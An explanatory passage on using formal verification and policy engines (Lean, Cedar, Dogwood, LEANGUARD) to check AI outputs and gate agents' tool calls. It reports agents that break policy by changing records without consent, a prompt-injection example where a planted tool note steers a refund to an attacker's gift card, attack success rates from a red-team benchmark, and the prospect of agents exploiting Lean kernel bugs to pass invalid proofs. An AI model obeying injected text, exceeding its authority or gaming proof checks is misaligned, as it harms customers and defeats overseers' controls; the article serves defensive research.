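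Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because it requires three calls to language models. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) tries to make smaller models good enough for such translations. It trains a seven-billion-parameter model, using agreement between translations as a sign of which ones are right. An and colleagues also report difficulties with numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions and ambiguous pronouns. They note that they made most of the wrong answers in their test mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

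### Financial claims

Checkers make fewer mistakes when language models have less to translate. VeriFin (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026), the financial checker mentioned in the second section, gives the language model little to translate. American companies file their accounts with tags that identify each number, its period and its unit. The model proposes which numbers and formula to use for a question, but VeriFin takes the values from the tagged filing. The formula must come from the question, the filing or a documented definition. If VeriFin can't establish a value or the formula, it abstains.

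For example, one question asks for Apple's total operating expenses in its 2025 financial year. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, so the total is $62,151 million. With v for the chatbot's figure in millions, the solver checks

`x₁ = 34,550,   x₂ = 27,601,   |x₁ + x₂ − v| ≤ 0.5`

The last condition allows for rounding to the nearest million.

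The test cited in the second section used 600 questions about company filings. The chatbot answered 92 of them wrong, and VeriFin accepted none of those answers. The summary by Kekatos and colleagues mistakenly gives the number of wrong answers as 600. VeriFin wasn't especially cautious either. With answers from another model, Qwen3-30B, it accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

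*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to less tidy evidence. With tagged filings, 99.8% of the answers it accepted were correct. On a set of 67 questions about financial documents, 87.9% of accepted answers were correct, although the four wrong ones contained numbers that appear in the reference answers or follow from them. On longer answers written by AI agents that had looked up data, 76.7% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a model judge.

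Guan and colleagues also had a language model classify 190 errors made by financial agents. It attributed 145 of them to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to faulty accounting or arithmetic. One agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Nobody has checked the classification by hand, but if it is roughly right, a solver that only redoes the arithmetic will miss nearly all of the errors.

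### Clinical reports

A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what is visible in the image, and an impression section, which gives the diagnosis. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) check whether the impression follows from the findings in AI-written chest X-ray reports.

A language model converts the findings into a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs looks blunted. Another model drafted the medical rules, which clinicians corrected. For each diagnosis in the impression, the solver looks for a case in which the findings and the rules hold but the diagnosis is false. If no such case exists, the report supports the diagnosis. For example, a blunted angle implies fluid around the lung. The same test can reveal a diagnosis that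 the findings imply but the report omits.

Singh and colleagues tried this with seven models. On two collections of X-rays with known diagnoses, they removed every diagnosis that a report's own findings didn't support. For every model, this raised precision (the share of the remaining diagnoses that were correct) by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. It also lowered the share of true diagnoses that the reports contained by 1.0 to 9.2 points. Some correct diagnoses were removed because the model had not written down the evidence for them or the translation had missed it.

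The method treats any finding that a report doesn't mention as absent. Radiologists follow that convention when they write reports, so the assumption is more reasonable here than in fact-checking. Formal verification experts examined 100 of the translations and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

The solver has no access to the X-ray, so if a model misses the blunted angle and reports a healthy lung, the report still passes because its findings and impression agree. Singh and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on correct findings, a faithful translation and accurate medical rules, and leave the radiologist to check the findings.

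### The same idea in Lean

Gupte and Ramesh S. tried checking text with Lean 4 at General Motors (*Towards Autoformalization of LLM-Generated Outputs for Requirement Verification*, 2025). A language model translated two English statements into Lean propositions, a person specified which variables meant the same thing, and the model tried to prove that each proposition implied the other.

In one of their two experiments, Gupte and Ramesh S. had a model try to prove that a requirement for a seat-belt reminder matched a test scenario that another model had written from it. The model couldn't, and they took this as a sign of a discrepancy. The scenario did contain extra conditions, but a failed proof attempt doesn't refute a statement, since the model may have missed a proof that exists.

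In the other experiment, Lean accepted a proof that two requirements for a seat-belt chime were equivalent, although their English versions differ. The first requires a chime when the average speed is greater than or equal to a set limit, and the second only when it is greater, so they conflict when the speed is exactly at the limit and the belt is fastened. The difference must have been lost during translation or when the person matched the variables, before Lean checked anything.

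## How does a specification proved in Lean come to govern running software?

The shop's `check` function can read a refund request directly because the request's fields already have definite types. This avoids the kind of translation that lost the difference between the two seat-belt rules. But `check` and its theorem are only text in a Lean file, and the shop needs a program that checks its agent's requests before they reach the payment system. There are four ways to get one.

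| Route | What the proof covers | What the shop still has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the Lean code and run it | The Lean function | Lean's compiler and runtime, the C compiler, and any hand-written replacements | Building production software in a language with few developers and libraries |
| Prove theorems about the production code | The production source code | The tool that translates the code into Lean, and the production compiler | Updating the proofs whenever the code changes |
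| Require a proof with every request | That one request | The kernel, and the program that states the theorem | Finding and checking a proof each time |
| Test the production code against a Lean model | The model | That the tests would expose any important difference | Maintaining the same logic twice |

Verified monitors are older than Lean 4. In 2014 Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published ModelPlex, a method for computer-controlled machines such as cars and robots. An engineer first proves that a mathematical model of the machine is safe, for example that a car always stops before an obstacle. ModelPlex then derives an arithmetic condition on the sensor readings and control commands, and proves that the model allows any behavior meeting it. If the condition fails, the real car may have departed from the model and the safety proof may not apply, so the car switches to a fallback such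 as braking. A successor called VeriPhy (2018) extended the proofs down to machine code by using CakeML, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, but Lean has no such compiler.

### Compiling the Lean code

For a rule as small as the shop's, compiling `check` is the most direct route, and LEANGUARD takes it with its tool-call policies. A larger program, lean-zip, gives some idea of how reliable the result is. AI agents wrote this version of the zlib compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any data under a gigabyte.

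In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described an attempt to break a partly verified Lean program. A Claude agent ran the compiled program on 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the code that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. When n was close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to about 23, so the program could then try to read far more data into memory than it had reserved. A 156-byte file could trigger the error. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, released a fix on April 14, according to its *Lean 4.29.1* (2026).

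Compiled code can also differ from the definition that the proof is about, because Lean lets authors replace one with the other. Library authors do this for speed, but nothing forces the replacement to be equivalent:

```lean
def approveAll (s : Record) (c : Call) : Bool := true

@[implemented_by approveAll]
def check (s : Record) (c : Call) : Bool :=
  decide (c.amount ≤ s.total)
```

Lean still accepts the theorem `check_correct`, since proofs use the definition as written. The compiled program calls `approveAll` instead and approves a refund of any size. A similar attribute, `extern`, substitutes a function written in C or another language, which Lean can't inspect. According to Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the trusted base includes the assumption that every such replacement is equivalent to the definition it replaces.

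In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported an accidental mismatch of this kind in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The company had found the fault in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an enormous position, the function's definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result as a step in a proof. Trail of Bits combined it with an ordinary proof about the definition to prove that the empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from this contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

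Mathematicians can protect themselves by listing the axioms that a theorem depends on. Three are standard in Lean, and any others deserve suspicion. If an engineer adds an axiom that every refund satisfies `RefundOk`, for example, the list will include it. Since version 4.29, each computation that `native_decide` runs also appears there as an axiom of its own, a change that Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced to Lean's users. (An older bug, since fixed, could leave `native_decide` out of the list altogether, according to Lean's release notes.)

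The axiom list doesn't protect a shop that compiles its checker. `check_correct` doesn't use `native_decide`, so its axioms look normal even if the compiled `check` gives different answers. If the checker had used the faulty string function, the running program would have returned wrong verdicts even though the theorem was true. A shop can reduce this risk by searching its code and libraries for replacements, and by testing the compiled checker as it would any other program.

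Verified Lean code can also reach production without Lean's compiler. SampCert, a library that adds random noise to statistics so that they don't reveal individuals' data, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and runs in Amazon's Clean Rooms service. According to a June presentation by Lean FRO (2026), SampCert uses its own small program to turn the Lean code into production code. SampCert's users have to trust that program instead of the compiler.

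### Proving theorems about the production code

A company whose software is written in another language may prefer to verify it as it is. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean functions, and engineers prove theorems about those functions. According to the Lean FRO, they verify the code as ordinary software engineers write it and adapt the proofs when somebody optimizes the code for new hardware.

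The proofs apply to the Lean translation, so a mistake in Aeneas could mean they don't hold for the Rust code. The Ethereum Foundation lists its assumptions for a similar project, which extracts parts of a virtual machine called SP1 into Lean. Two of them are that the extraction works properly and that any later compilation of the extracted code preserves its meaning. The shop would similarly have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler, but not Lean's compiler or runtime.

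### Requiring a proof with every request

The gatekeeper in the Safeguarded AI plan would require a proof for each action. For a $500 refund on an order of $989.70, the proof is short:

```lean
theorem this_refund :
    RefundOk { total := 98970 } { amount := 50000 } := by
  simp [RefundOk]
```

If the kernel accepts the theorem, the refund goes ahead, and nobody has to trust a compiled version of `check`. But `check` would give the same answer with much less work. Proofs are more useful for rules that no procedure can decide in every case, such as the one for bulk-refund scripts. The agent that writes the script could also prove that it follows the rule, and the shop would only have to check the proof.

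The shop must write the theorem statement itself, because otherwise the agent could prove something easier. It should also treat the proof as untrusted, because an agent trying to finish a task might find a way to make the kernel accept an invalid proof. AI tools showed in 2026 that this was possible.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel lacked a check on certain data types defined in terms of other types. When a type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the kernel could lose track of the parameter before checking it. Putting an invalid expression there made it possible to prove anything. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, by exploiting a different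 bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

Three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness bugs fixed by August 10, including these two. Two of the five could let a false proof pass comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an outside checker. The September release fixed three more, also found with AI, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

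De Moura notes that ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the Collatz bug. An attacker had to write a program that passed a malformed definition directly to the kernel. Such bugs therefore pose little risk to an engineer who proves `check_correct` in good faith, but they do pose a risk to a team that accepts proofs from its agent. So far the danger is mostly theoretical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

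Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of the usual defense, which is to run several checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. Isabelle and other proof assistants in its tradition don't need stored proofs, because their implementation languages prevent code outside the kernel from creating a theorem.

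There is now some evidence against Paulson's view. After the Collatz episode, a researcher at OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. Stored proofs also suit this use because the shop can check one in a separate process without running any of the agent's code there.

Lean's developers have since applied formal verification to the kernel itself. Since October, Lean has included a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean under Joachim Breitner's supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a proof that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked that proof, and con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore had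 an AI system translate it into Rust and used Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to fool both checkers.

con-leche can check all of Mathlib, a library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Checking a proof about one refund should therefore be quick, although finding the proof and running the agent's code in a sandbox would add time.

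### Cedar: a model, proofs and random tests

AWS chose to test production code against a Lean model for Cedar, its language for access-control policies. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain people or programs to perform certain actions. When a request arrives, the engine finds the policies that apply and combines them. Leaving out some details, the rule in Lean is

```lean
def authorize (permits forbids : List Policy) : Decision :=
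  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty then .allow else .deny
```

where the two lists contain only policies whose conditions the request satisfies. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe seven properties that they proved about the model:

1. If any forbid policy applies, the engine denies the request.
2. If no permit policy applies, the engine denies the request.
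3. If the engine allows a request, at least one permit policy applies.
4. The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.
5. The engine can skip policies that its indexing marks as irrelevant without changing the decision.
6. If the validator accepts a policy, running it never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
7. Every function finishes.

The second and third are equivalent because the engine either allows or denies each request. The sixth took the most work, and 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof concern the validator. All seven hold regardless of what a company's policies are for, even for a policy that permits every refund.

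The Lean model has 1,673 lines, while the production Rust code, which also parses policies and explains errors, has 15,693. The model took a median of 6 microseconds to evaluate a request, and the Rust engine took 10. Both times are for compiled code. Lean checks the proofs beforehand, which takes about three minutes including compilation.

AWS could therefore have put the compiled model into production without losing speed. Disselkoen and colleagues rejected this because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and finding a fault might mean stepping through generated C code. They also worried that a compiler bug could cause memory errors, which C doesn't prevent. The overflow in lean-zip's runtime later showed that this kind of worry was reasonable. The team also considered verifying the Rust directly, but judged in 2024 that the available tools couldn't handle enough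 of the language.

AWS generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests and gives each one to both the Lean and Rust versions. Any disagreement means one of them is wrong. Other tests check properties of the Rust code alone, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy. AWS runs each kind of test for six hours a day.

Trying to prove the properties exposed four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing found 21 more, ten of them disagreements between the Rust and Lean versions. One disagreement arose because the two versions measured the length of a string differently, and AWS dropped the feature because it would have confused users. Another arose because the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid form of internet address, so the tests also help to check the specification.

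Random tests miss bugs that their inputs rarely trigger. They never produced the input that made the validator run forever, and they missed an error in how the Rust engine handled `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group and so affects who gets access. Disselkoen and colleagues found that in a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions in one generator's policies were just "true" or "false", so they added a generator that produces more complicated conditions.

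The method also works for software not designed with proofs in mind. AI agents have copied 4,071 functions of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. They tested each copy against the original before proving anything about it. Andrews and Zhang report in *Formalizing CPython* (2026) that the work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

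### Cedar policies for AI agents

Cedar now controls AI agents in a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and blocks every call that no policy permits. The shop could allow refunds of up to $500 like this:

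```
permit (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
        resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 50000 };
```

The fields under `context.input` come from the agent's own tool call. They are fine for checking a refund amount, because the tool will pay the amount in the call. They are less suitable for checking facts, such as when an order was placed. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* includes a rule against refunds more than 90 days after the order, but the rule takes the order date from an input field. If the agent can fill in that field freely, a wrong date can allow a refund on an older order. In a safer example from the same article, a customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter.

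People can write the policies in English and have a language model translate them into Cedar. The service then analyzes the result with an SMT solver and can detect, for instance, that a policy requiring a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers permits nothing, or that a ban on refunds under $500 overrides a permission for refunds under $100.

The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a company bans bulk discounts on limited-edition products, then changes the ban to cover only orders of more than 200. Cedar's analysis reports the new version as more permissive. For example, it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old version would have refused, even though the added condition looks like a restriction.

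This works because Cedar has no general loops and its policies can't change any data. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) translate policies into formulas that a solver can always decide in principle. In their tests, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

Cedar's seven theorems cover the Lean model of the language, and AWS relies on tests to link that model to the Rust engine. The theorems therefore don't support a claim as strong as the one Byron Cook, who founded AWS's automated reasoning group, made in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. He said that mathematical proof gives certainty that a system "cannot misbehave". Cook also said he most fears silent failures, in which a gap in the policy authorizes something its designers never intended. An engine that implements Cedar perfectly would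 still allow such an action, though the policy analysis might reveal the gap first.

### Rules about past events

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it can't express "no more than $5,000 in total" unless another program keeps the running total. In late July 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events. A rule can depend on whether something happened within a given period, how many times it happened, or what the amounts add up to. For example, it can permit an agent to sell shares only if somebody approved the sale of the same number of shares in the same company within the past hour.

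The events are tool calls and their outcomes. Typing "yes" in a chat doesn't create an event, so the shop would have to turn its confirmation step into a tool call, perhaps through a button that the customer presses.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* repeats AWS's example of how such rules can go wrong. An agent with a $5,000 limit requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. Dogwood records a request when the agent makes a call and a response when the call finishes, and the rule's author has to choose whether to add up the requests or the responses.

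| Request | Total of responses | Verdict when counting responses | Total of requests, including this one | Verdict when counting requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

No transfer has finished when the third request arrives, so the rule that counts responses lets $6,000 through. Counting requests instead of responses prevents this, but a transfer that later fails can still use up part of the limit.

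The trading firm's `DailyTotal` rule has the same weakness. It adds each new trade only to those already executed, so the three trades of $60,000 would all pass if the agent requested them at once. A proof that the day's total stays within the limit would have to assume that each trade finishes before the firm checks the next one.

Cedar's analysis is good at tasks like comparing the two versions of the transfer rule, but it doesn't support Dogwood's temporal conditions. To compare ordinary policies, the solver looks for a single request, with its accompanying data, on which they differ. A temporal rule also depends on the history, which can be any length, so the solver would have to search all possible histories. Dogwood is based on part of a first-order temporal logic, and no algorithm can always determine whether any history satisfies a given formula in the full logic.

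Checking the one history that happened is much easier. Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the temporal condition from the event log and passes the result to Cedar as an extra field in the request. Cedar's analysis can't account for how Dogwood computed that field. AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that companies using only Cedar keep the full analysis. An engineer could still prove in Lean, by induction on the length of the history, that a temporal rule enforces a limit, but a solver wouldn't produce the proof automatically.

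In AgentCore, the history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. A new session starts a new count, as AWS's *Temporal policies* warns, so the shop's software, not the agent, should choose the ID. Adding or changing a temporal policy ends the open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history. No condition can use history more than 24 hours old.

A Dogwood rule could therefore stop the shop's agent from refunding the same order twice in one conversation, but it wouldn't reliably stop the agent from refunding it in full on Monday and again on Tuesday. To prevent that, the checker needs the total of past refunds from the shop's database.

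## Can Lean policies control what an agent does?

LEANGUARD, the tool-call checker from the first section, gives a Lean policy facts from a company's database and a record of the agent's earlier actions. Researchers at Case Western Reserve University and the University of Texas at Austin described it in November 2026. It is the closest anyone has come to connecting a Lean specification to a runtime check on a language model's actions.

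In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a customer wants to exchange an item. One of the agent's tools returns text in which an attacker has planted a false note that the customer has already approved the exchange. An unguarded agent follows the note and settles the price difference with the attacker's gift card. With LEANGUARD, the call fails two rules, because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed anything. The agent must then ask the customer, who has to confirm on a separate, trusted screen before the exchange goes ahead.

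### From a tool call to a decision

The agent calls its tools as usual and never writes Lean. The software that runs the agent intercepts each call and passes it to an adapter, code that connects LEANGUARD to the shop's systems. The adapter takes a snapshot of the database, checks the form of the arguments, and works out the facts the policy needs, such as who owns the order. Each snapshot carries a digest, a short code that changes if the relevant records change. A customer's confirmation is tied to both the exact call and this digest, so it no longer counts if those records change.

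LEANGUARD also records each approved call in an event journal before the tool runs, then adds the outcome later. A call whose outcome stays unknown still counts against any limit, so a spending rule can include transfers that haven't finished. The Dogwood rule that counted responses missed these transfers.

A policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit marks an action as one that the agent may take, and without a permit the answer is no. A requirement is a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. Write c for everything the decision depends on, namely the call, the evidence and the history. If P, R and F are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply, then LEANGUARD's decision D is

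```
D(c) = allow  ⇔  (∃ p ∈ P, p(c))  ∧  (∀ r ∈ R, r(c))
                 ∧  (∀ f ∈ F, ¬f(c))  ∧  ErrorFree(c)
```

The shop would need one permit, for the refund tool, and three requirements: this refund plus any earlier ones must not exceed the order's total, the money must go to the original payment method, and the customer must have confirmed this exact refund. The table applies the formula to Chen Silva's $989.70 order, which Silva paid for with a gift card.

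| Request | Permit | Within total | Original method | Confirmed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $989.70 to the Mastercard, which Silva confirms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| $989.70 to the gift card, without asking Silva | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |
| $989.70 to the gift card, which Silva confirms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| The same refund again the next day | Yes | No | Yes | No, already used | Deny |
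| $100 to the gift card, while the database is down | Yes | Error | Error | Yes | Deny |

The last row shows why the formula needs `ErrorFree`. Suppose a rule allows a refund only if nobody has refunded the order before, and a programmer writes this condition as "not `alreadyRefunded`". If the refund record is missing and the software treats a missing value as false, "not" turns it into true and the refund passes. LEANGUARD keeps errors separate from false values and denies the call if any relevant part of the policy returns an error. This caution also blocks some calls unnecessarily. Of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped in its customer-service tests, 72 failed only because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices.

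The retail policy in those tests has 17 rules in 97 lines of Lean, plus some shared definitions. Besides payment and confirmation, it covers matters such as whether the customer has logged in and whether the order has arrived. An AI tool drafted it from the benchmark's English policy, and the researchers corrected the draft by hand.

### Rules about earlier events

LEANGUARD has three operators for rules about the past. PREVIOUS means that something was true at the preceding event. ONCE means that it was true at some earlier point. SINCE means that one condition has held continuously since an event that met another. Leaving out some features, the last two look like this in Lean, with the newest event first in the list:

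```lean
def once {α : Type} (p : α → Bool) : List α → Bool
  | [] => false
  | e :: earlier => p e || once p earlier

def since {α : Type} (p q : α → Bool) : List α → Bool
  | [] => false
  | e :: earlier => q e || (p e && since p q earlier)
```

Suppose the shop lets customers withdraw a confirmation. Let q mean "this event is a confirmation" and p mean "this event is not a withdrawal". If the customer confirms and the agent then looks up the order, `since p q` starts from the lookup. The lookup is neither a confirmation nor a withdrawal, so the function moves back one event, finds the confirmation and returns true. If the customer confirms and then withdraws, the function stops at the withdrawal and returns false. `once q` returns true in both cases, so a shop that used it would refund a customer who had changed their mind.

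An author can limit each operator to a time window or to events that share a customer, a conversation or an order. Without such a limit, an agent could satisfy "look up the order first" by looking up somebody else's order.

### What the theorem covers

The evaluator, the code that applies the rules, must handle time windows, nested operators and errors, which leaves many places for bugs. Sankar and colleagues therefore define what a policy means separately from the evaluator, and prove in Lean that the two agree. Their definition uses the library from Vin, Miller and Fremont's *LeanLTL* (2025), which represents a statement about time as the set of all traces, or sequences of states, that satisfy it.

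The library has only future-time operators, and Vin and colleagues mention past-time operators as possible future work. Sankar and colleagues work around this by reversing the history, so that moving forward along the trace means moving back in time. PREVIOUS then becomes "next", ONCE becomes "finally" and SINCE becomes "until".

LeanLTL has two versions of "next", which differ only at the end of a finite trace, where no next state exists. Strong next is false there and weak next is true. LEANGUARD uses strong next. With weak next, "the agent's previous step was to look up the order" would be true of an agent that had taken no previous step.

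For a temporal formula φ and a history h, the central theorem has the form

`evaluate φ h = true  ⇔  trace(h) ⊨ ⟦φ⟧`

where ⟦φ⟧ is the formula's meaning in LeanLTL and ⊨ here means "satisfies". Sankar and colleagues extend the result to combinations of permits, requirements and forbids, and then to the whole decision, including errors. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a proof. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on a nonstandard axiom or on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

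The theorem holds for every history and every meaning of the basic predicates, so it can't show that those predicates are defined correctly. If a programmer defines "the customer owns this order" so that it is true of everyone, the evaluator still agrees with the temporal semantics, and any customer can return any order. Cedar's seven theorems have the same limit.

For a separate set of security tests, Sankar and colleagues also proved that a particular policy admits a call only if the call uses a tool with a reviewed contract, has a valid grant of authority for each of its effects, and carries an unused confirmation if it needs one. A contract describes the arguments a tool takes and what the tool can change. A shop could read this theorem and decide whether it wants such a policy.

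Both kinds of theorem apply to a running agent only if the adapter reports the database accurately and every call that matters goes through LEANGUARD. They also depend on Lean's compiler being correct, because the live system runs compiled code.

### Results on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues ran 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from *τ²-Bench* with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task without a guard, with a guard that returned only a notice that it had not executed the call, and with a guard whose feedback named the broken rule and added a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

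Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LEANGUARD, they made none. Seventeen of the 33 calls broke a rule about the order of events, for example by changing a phone line before identifying the customer. The true total without a guard is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

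That zero follows from the design, since LEANGUARD runs only the calls its policy allows. It confirms that the software works as intended but doesn't show that the policy covers everything it should. The comparison with two other guards also favors LEANGUARD, because it counts violations of LEANGUARD's own policy. Agents broke that policy in 22 conversations with ToolSafe, which uses a model to check each call, and in 36 with Progent, which uses symbolic rules.

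A model judge gives a rough idea of what the Lean policy misses. It compared the agents' calls with the benchmark's full English policy and flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those with LEANGUARD and feedback. LEANGUARD had allowed every call in the 88 flagged conversations in the second group. Some of the judge's objections were mistaken, such as those to 18 activations of phone roaming when the phones were abroad. Others revealed real gaps, such as the lack of a Lean rule against transferring a customer to a human too early.

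The effect on task success varied by domain:

| Domain | No guard | Guard without feedback | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall drop with feedback, from 72.7% to 70.9%, is small enough to be due to chance. But the drop was larger in retail, where the agents completed about 45 fewer tasks out of 570. Sankar and colleagues repeated the test four times with one model on a smaller set of tasks, and its retail success rate fell from 86.9% to 75.0%. One possible reason is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy and blocked 158 calls.

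### Correcting a denied call

Feedback helped agents recover from denials, but recovery was still rare. After a denial, agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases with feedback and 5.5% without it. They also repeated blocked calls less often with feedback.

Lean can also look for a correction itself. The search tries up to 32 variations of the call, with arguments x′ in place of the original x, until it can prove for one of them that

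`EditOK(x, x′)  ∧  D(c with x′) = allow`

`EditOK` specifies which changes preserve what the customer wanted. For example, suppose an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and asks to spend 70 more. The search can propose 40 instead if the task allows a smaller amount.

Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 denials from their tests. Changing the arguments could help with only 252 of them, since most of the others needed an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no call at all. Lean found and proved a correction for 88 of the 252, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Sixty-four of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method, as the agent needed to do in Silva's case.

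The live system doesn't use this search yet, so nobody knows how much it would help. When agents made the same correction on their own, they completed the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of 66 when they didn't. This doesn't show that the correction caused the success, because an agent that corrects one mistake may also do better on the rest of the task. The proof also depends on `EditOK`. A refund to the gift card obeys the shop's rule, but Silva asked for the money on a credit card and might prefer to keep the tablet.

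### Results under attack

The customers in *τ²-Bench* may ask for things the policy forbids, but they don't try to hijack the agent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harsher test. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent do harm. In an indirect attack, the user is honest, but somebody else has hidden instructions in something the agent reads or uses. Programs then inspect the simulated environment to see whether the attack worked, for instance whether an unauthorized payment went through.

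Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD in seven of DTap's 14 domains. They let the agents read public data and the customer's own records, but gave them no authority to change anything. Each cell of the table shows the figure without a guard, followed by the figure with LEANGUARD and feedback.

| Domain | Honest tasks completed | Direct attacks that worked | Indirect attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
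| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
| Computer files | 22.2% → 3.0% | Not tested | 5.3% → 0.0% |
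| All | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

LEANGUARD greatly reduces successful attacks, but it also greatly reduces the number of honest tasks completed. An agent that can't make bookings or trades can't be tricked into making bad ones, but it also can't do the customer's work. The researchers examined 1,918 honest tasks that agents completed only without the guard. In 992 of these, LEANGUARD had refused to register a medical patient, and in 810 it had blocked some other unauthorized change. The researchers acknowledge that the read-only setup overstates the protection. The percentages also exclude more than 3,000 conversations that the benchmark couldn't score, many because they grew too long for the model.

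Telecom kept its success rate because its honest tasks rarely require changing records. This shows that LEANGUARD can block harmful changes without interfering with reads, but not that it can tell a harmful refund from an honest one when an attacker is trying to make the two look alike. The *τ²-Bench* tests allowed refunds but had no attackers, so refunds under attack, the case that matters most to a shop, remain untested.

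### Harm in the reply

LEANGUARD approved no changes to the environment in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. In 158 of them it approved no calls at all, and in the other 131 it approved only requests to read data. The harm was in what the agents wrote, which gave customers a wrong bill amount, asked for passport or card details under a false pretext, or altered a diagnosis.

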